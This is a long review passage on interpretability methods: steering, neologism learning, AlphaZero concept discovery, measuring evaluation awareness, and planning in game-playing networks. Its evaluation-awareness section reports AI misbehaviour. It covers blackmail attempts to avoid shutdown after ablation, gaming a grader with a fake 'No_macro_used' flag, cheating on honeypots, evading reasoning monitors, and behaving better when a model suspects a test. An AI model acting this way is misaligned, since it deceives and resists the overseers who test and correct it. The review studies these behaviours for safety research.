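AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B write about a chosen concept. It scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. A zero on any one of these made the total zero, so a method could not win by repeating the concept endlessly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts, while a difference between averages was among the best methods for detection.

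Part of the trouble with sparse autoencoders was the choice of features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. If a researcher picks a feature by the texts that activate it and it doesn't steer the model, that doesn't show that the model ignores the concept, because the researcher may have picked the wrong feature to test.

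Average scores can also hide failures on individual prompts. Nadaf found that steering almost never lowered a task's average accuracy, but cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on many examples. Such examples are worth reading one by one, because they may show that the steering direction represents something other than the concept it is labeled with.

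## Naming concepts for which people have no word

A steering experiment can show that a direction affects a model's behaviour even when nobody can say what the direction represents. Researchers often find an existing word for it by reading more examples. But a model may also use a concept that people have no word for, and then researchers have to invent a name, define it, and check the definition.

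### The argument for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that look shared differ in detail. The paper's example of a machine concept is the idea behind move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and nobody has yet explained the general idea behind it.

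They then describe interpretability as a communication problem, in which people need to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own to it. Existing words can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new name, such as sentiment_M (M for machine), would remind researchers that the machine's concept may differ from the human one. New words also combine with the rest of the language, and the ones that stay in use tend to be neither too specific nor too vague to be useful. They conclude that understanding AI requires new words.

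The first premise is an assumption, and move 37 is weak support for it. A program can find a surprising move by calculating further ahead than people can, without having any concept they lack.

### Would a long description do?

People can describe a new concept by combining existing words, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may work for any concept. They still argue for new words because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that existing ones are inadequate. For an auditor who has found a suspicious direction, an accurate description would be enough, even if it took a paragraph.

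In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) defend the stronger claim that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their case is a counting argument that treats a property as a set of internal states. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many properties but only countably many finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N properties. Fewer than 2^k descriptions are shorter than k bits, so most properties need a description about N bits long, which is far too long to write down.

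This argument has little bearing on directions, because a list of 4,096 numbers and a threshold already describes one in finite terms, even if it doesn't help anyone understand it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use properties beyond human concepts. They suggest looking for a structure that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they intervene on it, and for which every proposed meaning is poor or unstable. The last condition is hard to interpret because a bad label may come from a bad explainer, as with sparse autoencoder features. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that most interpretability methods start from human concepts, so the lack of confirmed alien concepts may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

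### Teaching a model a new word

Neologism learning adds one new token to a frozen language model and trains only its embedding vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, test the method in detail. They add "Give me a ~c answer" to ordinary questions, where ~c is the new token. Each question comes with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't. For each answer y to a prompt x, let

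r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

where p is the probability with the current embedding and p₀ is the probability before training. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) − log σ(β r(chosen))

Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u), and β is a constant. The first term makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the second keeps the chosen answer's absolute probability from falling. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

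The position paper had already described an early version that used a new word for variety. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it mostly said 5 or 7 and found the number only about 20% of the time even with 100 guesses, whereas random guessing would succeed 69% of the time with ten. Adding the new word made the guesses much more varied. Another word, based on the answers Gemma had rated highest and lowest, captured what Gemma rates as a good answer. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits its tendency to rate refusals low.

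The later study used Gemma-3-4B and seven concepts, with 2,100 training examples per concept. To get a definition, the researchers asked the model twelve questions about the new word, such as what ~c responses are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised the replies as an instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction and measured how far the answers moved from the model's default behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%), a test they call plug-in evaluation. They also tested single words that the model offered as synonyms.

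| Concept | New word | Model's definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the definitions worked almost as well as the new words (83% against 92%), although the model had never seen a description of any of the concepts. But the model's replies may not have explained what the word meant. The questions also included the request for a ~c answer, so the replies could have shown the behaviour, and Gemini could have described that behaviour instead. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

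A definition can also score well and still be inaccurate. The definition for wrong answers called for confused or unhelpful responses, and allowed random strings of characters and refusals. It scored 127% because it made the answers even more incorrect than the training examples. The test measures how wrong the answers are, but not whether they are wrong in the same way as the training examples.

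### Synonyms that make sense only to the model

Some of the synonyms looked like mistakes but worked, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma's synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. Its tiramisu recipe, after an introductory line, was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

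Some of the other odd synonyms may simply come from the words used to initialize the new embeddings. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the short-answer word, which started as "accurate", were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Those for the "like" word, which started as "single", were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The trained embeddings probably still carried some of the starting word's meaning. Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting word. "Lack" is harder to explain this way because the embedding that produced it started from "accurate".

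### A word that steers may not work as a name

Nearly all of these concepts already have ordinary names. Researchers need named concepts to check the method, but tests on them can't show whether it works for concepts that have no name. The closest to an unnamed concept was the kind of answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. When the researchers asked for answers that were also short and full of numbers, the combined score was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples.

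For concepts that are easy to describe, a new word may bring no benefit. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B. The new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary instruction. For child-friendly answers, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both words together lowered the child-friendliness score to 23.4%, so new words don't always combine as easily as ordinary words do. Asked to define the word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes coined other words, such as "Poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were failed attempts to output the new token.

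A word can also change a model's answers without the model recognising the concept in a text. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in 96 training runs on two small Qwen models. They asked the models whether a passage contained the new word's concept, and which of two passages contained more of it. Words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a ~c answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training loss. Words trained through questions about them, such as naming the behaviour in a passage, passed for every model and concept, except that one of 18 runs narrowly missed the threshold. Africa and Holmes also let the model output the new token, so it could use the word as well as read it.

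Other follow-ups train the new word on different data. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a token on text about a concept, for example a Wikipedia article with every "Eiffel Tower" replaced by the new token. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses new tokens for skills that a model should be able to combine. To name a direction found inside a model, a researcher could try training a word with steered answers as the chosen examples and unsteered answers as the rejected ones. But the word might reproduce the behaviour through a different mechanism, since many different vectors can have the same effect.

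It is also unclear when a model can define a word it has learned this way. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, raises the possibility that a model is less likely to be able to do so when the task depends less on particular words. If so, the method would work least well for the concepts that most need a new name.

### Finding unnamed concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play far better than any person and players have named ideas for centuries. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studies AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The program combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

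The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart in strength, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a vector v that separated them:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · h_t(chosen) ≥ v · h_t(rejected) at every step t

Here h_t is the network's activation after t moves. The inequality needs a positive margin, since v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates keeps most of them at zero. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The method uses no human labels. As with a probe, though, a vector that separates the two groups may not be one that AlphaZero uses.

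The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They found positions that fitted the concept's vector and chose a version that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if training on its positions helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and this test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

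To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the network's activations, first using activations on grandmasters' games and then using activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passes this test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some people may still have it.

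One surviving concept covered two quite different plans. In the first, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop. The weakness later made it worth giving up the queen for a long-term advantage. In the second, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Chess players have words for each part of these plans, but Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the plans had in common. They linked the concept's vector to known concepts, such as control of space, but these described it only partly.

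### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The researchers taught the concepts through examples instead of naming them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first attempted puzzles for three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
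|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be highly significant, but that standard error looks too small. If the 13 concepts are the sample, eight rises and two falls with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A sign test, which counts only rises and falls, gives p ≈ 0.11.

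The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as looking for counterintuitive moves. The study included a comparison with random positions for the machine student but not for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the possibility of such priming, and call the study a proof of concept. The results are encouraging evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero's examples, but they don't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts.

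Later chess research adds a little evidence for both sides. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts such as control of the centre were detectable with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level transformer, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, though the drop in accuracy shows only that the human concepts become harder to detect. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had language models explain strong moves and scored each explanation by how well its idea applied to new positions. The models did poorly when asked directly, but searching for properties present in one continuation and not another nearly tripled their average score. Ordinary language can therefore sometimes describe more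 of a program's play than a first attempt suggests.

### Testing a name

A good name and definition should let someone who has never seen the original examples predict where the concept is active. The interpretability score for sparse autoencoder features tests this with a language model, and people can take the same test. The definition should also reproduce the concept's effect when placed in a prompt, as in plug-in evaluation. A name can pass only one of these tests. For example, "lack" shortens a model's answers when used in a prompt, but a person who knew only that word would not predict short answers.

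Both tests need to compare the new definition with an existing word and with a definition written for a different concept. If either does just as well, the new definition has added nothing. A language model also shouldn't be the only judge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which uses a library of more than 33,000 machine-named concepts, warns that a model can give a fluent name to a meaningless pattern and that another model may then approve it. The paper therefore examines whether people can recover a meaning from the same evidence, and whether the machine's name is at least as good as theirs.

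A concept that people really lack might fail this check at first, just as the grandmasters initially missed most of AlphaZero's moves. Testing people again after some teaching would be fairer. One group could study the definition, another the examples, and a third an equal number of unrelated examples. If people who studied the concept's examples did better than those who studied unrelated ones, they would have learned something specific to the concept. If people who studied the definition did as well as those who studied the concept's examples, the definition would have conveyed the concept.

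## Evaluation awareness measured by each method

People already have a phrase for evaluation awareness, but a typical vocabulary has no single token for it, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers have looked for this concept with most of the methods described so far, so it is a good case for comparing what each one adds.

Models sometimes say that they think they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that in autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it and said, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". Counting such statements gives a rate of stated awareness without access to activations. The internal methods are useful to the extent that they find awareness the model doesn't state.

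### Why it leaves traces such as "fake" and "fictional"

A model that recognises a test judges both that the situation isn't what it seems and that someone arranged it to see what the model would do. "Fake", "fictional" and "simulation" express only the first judgment, while "benchmark" is closer to the second. A chemistry question from a benchmark needn't seem fake, because the chemistry is real, so different tests may produce different words in a token list.

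These words also appear when there is no test. "Fictional" can mean that the model is playing a part. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to play characters such as a demon or a poet, and "fictional" often ranked high in the J-lens at the start of the model's turn. It did not when the system prompt told the model it was Claude. "Fake" can refer to the model's own work. In an audit of Opus 4.6, it appeared when the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one.

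### What a probe's labels measure

A probe could detect the combination of judgments directly, regardless of the words that accompany it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, which a model receives in real use. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests already look artificial to the model.

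*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six open models with about 7 to 49 billion parameters. It combines a linear probe with steering and uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a model states its awareness of being evaluated. The examples of natural conversation come from a large collection of real user exchanges, and those of evaluation come from benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

Real users make typos and refer to earlier messages, while benchmark questions tend to be polished and self-contained. A probe could separate the two kinds of prompt by detecting polish, even if the model never represented the benchmark questions as tests.

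Balancing the formats, as in the earlier example of forged documents, only partly solves this, because researchers know whether a text came from a benchmark but not whether the model represents it as a test. If a student pastes an exam question into a chat, the model might reasonably mistake it for a test. A good probe for recognition should also give a low score to a test disguised well enough that the model doesn't recognize it. A probe can therefore be accurate at separating tests from real use without being accurate at detecting recognition, and perfect accuracy on well-disguised tests would be a reason to doubt that it detects recognition at all.

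Another approach is to tell the model that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering vectors built this way for Opus 4.6. Each vector was the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Matching the prompts removes most differences in format, but the resulting direction may encode only what the model has just read, as in the earlier experiment with imagined Python, rather than something it would infer without being told.

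### A feature for fabricated content

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid the problem of labels, but researchers still have to interpret the features they find. Gurnee and colleagues describe an SAE feature that responds to hoaxes and April Fools' science papers. It was most active on dubious technical passages, including ones about neutron capture by bismuth-209 and a measurement of the Hubble constant. Someone reading these passages might label the feature "technical exposition", but its top J-lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

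The feature was also active on the blackmail scenario, a well-known safety test in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. The feature was most active on the emails' artificial-looking boilerplate. With the feature suppressed, the model said the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

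This feature seems to represent fabricated content in general, and the model's recognition of this test partly depends on it. Someone looking only for a feature labelled "evaluation" could have missed it. It might stay inactive on a test built from genuine documents, so it would be a poor general detector of evaluation awareness.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, can express both that a scenario is fake and that someone constructed it for a purpose. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and did not mention a test in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A list containing "fake" and "fictional" would not have conveyed that purpose.

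To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated a description for each. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

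The grader had to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of the task's format or subject. For example, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness (SWE-bench is a benchmark of software bugs), but not a description of the model methodically analysing code. This measure counts both recognising the style of a benchmark and suspecting that someone is checking for misbehaviour, although the first is a weaker state.

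The researchers applied the NLA measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. In ten of the 16, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never stated any awareness. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail evaluation. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have been detecting the topic rather than awareness.

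The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. One flagged description is also enough to count a transcript, so the error rate is higher per transcript than per description. If the method wrongly flags one description in a thousand, and the errors are independent, about 5% of transcripts will have at least one wrongly flagged description. The evaluations with rates just above 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness.

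The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, it found awareness less often than the model stated it. One reason is that it sampled only 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand, which can easily miss the passage where the model mentions the test. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage did not express awareness. A low NLA rate is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

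A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for using an NLA instead, because a model answering a follow-up question can reread everything and notice clues it hadn't put together while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. They suggest that an NLA has less room to make new inferences because it receives only one activation. This is plausible, although NLAs tend to confabulate.

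### A score from two words

Gurnee and colleagues built a much simpler measure from the J-lens. At each position they take the log-probabilities that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", and compare them with those of a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar":

score = mean log p(fictional, simulation) − mean log p(control words)

The score is averaged over the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful readouts. Subtracting the control words' average log-probability removes changes that affect nouns in general. For example, if the two test words have log-probabilities of −8 and −10, they average −9. If the control words average −12, the score is −9 − (−12) = 3. With natural logarithms, this means the test words are typically about 20 times as probable as the control words.

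The score has no natural cutoff. Ordinary use of Claude scores about 1, and the highest-scoring evaluations score two to three units higher. The researchers call the score a proof of concept and expect that a longer word list would work better, especially if a language model removed irrelevant cases such as conversations about novels.

The NLA method labeled the start of every assistant turn in a set of automated audits of Opus 4.6. It flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions (0.2%) as showing unspoken evaluation awareness. The score separated these 198 from 594 of the unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

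This is substantial agreement for a score based on two words, but flagged positions are so rare that the score couldn't replace the NLA. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that 1% of unflagged positions exceed would catch about 20% of the flagged ones. Across all 94,000 positions, about 40 flagged positions and roughly 940 unflagged ones would exceed the cutoff. Some of the 940 might be cases of awareness that the NLA missed, but the comparison can't show how many.

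### Three checks on both measures

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether their measure changed too. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the checks with the J-lens score.

| Check | NLA measure | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for Claude Code | Higher than Claude Code on 12 of 16 evaluations, and higher than Claude.ai chats on 10 |
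| Steering towards or away from "test" | Rose and fell as expected on all 6 evaluations | Rose and fell as expected on all 6 evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations | Lower on all 11, with 8 statistically significant |

Comparing evaluations with real use has the same weakness as the probes, because the texts also differ in format and subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly addressed this by including real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which can resemble an alignment test. The NLA measure stayed low on this traffic too. The J-lens score separates evaluations from real use less cleanly, since six of the 16 evaluations scored no higher than ordinary Claude.ai chats. The model may not have recognised these six as tests, or it may have recognised them without treating them as fictional.

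In the steering check, the researchers added or subtracted the vector for "this is a test" at a tenth of the typical length of an activation. The prompts stayed the same, so their format can't explain the effect, which appeared even on multiple-choice benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. But a readout could rise just because it detects the added vector, so the check shows that both methods are sensitive to this direction, not that the model uses it to represent a test it has recognised by itself.

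For the third check, realism edits, Claude rewrote evaluation prompts to resemble real requests, without changing the task or intervening on the activations. One chemistry problem originally gave measurements and four lettered answers. In the new version, a user says they have just made a compound in the lab, gives the same measurements, and asks which of the four substances it is. The system prompts stayed the same, which may be one reason some awareness remained.

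Realism edits change the format as well as how likely the model is to suspect a test, so a detector of exam-style wording would also pass this check. Steering and realism edits are more convincing together, because format can't easily explain the steering result and an artificially added vector can't explain the effect of realism edits. The two results make it likely that both measures track evaluation awareness to some extent.

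Neither measure is calibrated. If the NLA method flags 20% of an evaluation's transcripts, the model did not necessarily assign a 20% probability to being tested, or recognise the test in exactly 20% of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Agreement between the two methods doesn't provide ground truth either. Both read activations from the same model, so a passage about simulations could lead both to the same mistake. Gurnee and colleagues also reused the NLA study's transcripts and evaluations, so the second set of checks isn't an independent replication on new data. If the model recognized an evaluation and neither method could detect it, their matching false negatives would count as agreement.

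### Removing the awareness in the blackmail scenario

Gurnee and colleagues returned to Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail scenario to test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. They searched the J-lens's top 20 tokens at every layer and position for words that clearly expressed that the scenario was artificial, which produced the list of 28 tokens mentioned earlier. They then ablated the directions for all 28 tokens at every position, in the layers with meaningful readouts, and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

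| | No ablation | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Without the ablation, the model typically began its reasoning by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". With the ablation, the model treated the shutdown as real, and it attempted blackmail in 7% of runs. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 5,000 experiments. But the runs used only six similar prompts, so the result may not hold for other scenarios.

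Removing the J-lens directions for "scenario", "simulation" and "testing" should make the model less likely to say those words, so some fall in stated awareness is expected. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because "test" was not among the 28 tokens on the list. The rise in blackmail is more informative, because none of those tokens is related to blackmail.

The experiment's only baseline was no ablation. It lacked a control for general damage, such as removing 28 equally active directions unrelated to testing. The coherent reasoning in the published examples makes severe damage unlikely, but doesn't rule out a subtler effect.

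It is also unclear which part of evaluation awareness kept the model from blackmail. The model might have behaved well because it thought someone was watching, or it might have seen no need to act because it thought the shutdown was fictional. Most of the ablated words concern artificiality, so removing them could have made the threat seem real without affecting any belief about observers. If the model behaved well because it thought it was being watched, it may behave worse whenever it thinks nobody is watching, but if the fictional setting made blackmail pointless, the concern is how it responds to a real threat.

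In the other 93% of runs, the ablated model didn't attempt blackmail, and it usually reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. So its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. The 7% of runs with blackmail attempts show a tendency that the ordinary test, with 0 attempts in 180 runs, did not reveal. But 7% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use, where such situations are rare and nobody removes directions from its activations.

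### System cards from autumn 2026

Evaluation awareness has become more prominent in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The judge gave a score of 6 or more to 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

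A transcript scores 6 or more only if the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice or action. Recognition alone scores 5 or lower, so the share of transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 recognised a test could be higher than 43%. The figure also doesn't show whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving both matters unclear. The judge also infers the connection from readouts, which is weaker evidence than an intervention.

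OpenAI relies more on what its models write while reasoning. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. This figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 43% because the models, tests and definitions differ.

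GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to system card highlights quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models always to be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, a prediction that goes beyond the evidence from two models. Greater awareness combined with better evasion is a problem for measuring awareness by reading a model's reasoning, because a fall in stated awareness could just mean that the model had stopped writing it down.

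OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain legible in written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a possible example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model never mentioned this in its writing.

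A behavioural experiment gives some idea of how much evaluation awareness can affect the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

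peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from one environment. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that cheating would count against the model. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on only about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. It did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. Its low cheating rate on honeypots may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

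## Goals and plans found inside networks

A network that plays a board game has no tokens, so researchers looking for plans in it can't use lenses or verbalisers and have to train probes and intervene instead. Games have the advantage that their rules define what a future move is, and anyone can check later whether the network made it. The clearest evidence of plans comes from games, and it sets a standard for judging the evidence from language models.

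### Routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. The agent has no built-in component for predicting the effects of its actions. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each square and updates them three times before every move.

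Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. To test the first condition, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. On 1,000 new games, probes that read only the agent's 32 activations for that square did far better than probes that read the raw board, so the agent must have computed the information itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

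The agent built several of these routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some games it first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. In a more systematic test, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra updates in each. The probes predicted its later moves better after each round of updates. Across versions of the agent saved during training, those with more accurate probes also solved more extra levels when they had time to think, which suggests that the agent was not just settling on a choice, good or bad.

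For the third condition, the researchers built 400 levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half.

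| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route. In layer 3, their results varied so much that at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short path diverts the agent from it. The box's route in layer 3 is the most convincing result because random vectors hardly ever produced it.

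*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar network forms its routes. Certain numbers at each square store the direction in which a box there will move. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. At an obstacle, the network writes a negative value, and the same weights pass it back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets an alternative replace them. It is a concrete mechanism for rejecting a bad plan, a condition that Bush and colleagues had supported mainly with examples.

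### Later moves in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off its search through possible continuations and used only the network that outputs a move. This network is a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares like a position in a text, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time.

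"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the chess network Leela considers future moves. To focus on positions where rules of thumb would fail, the study selected 22,500 puzzles from a set of 900,000, keeping those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

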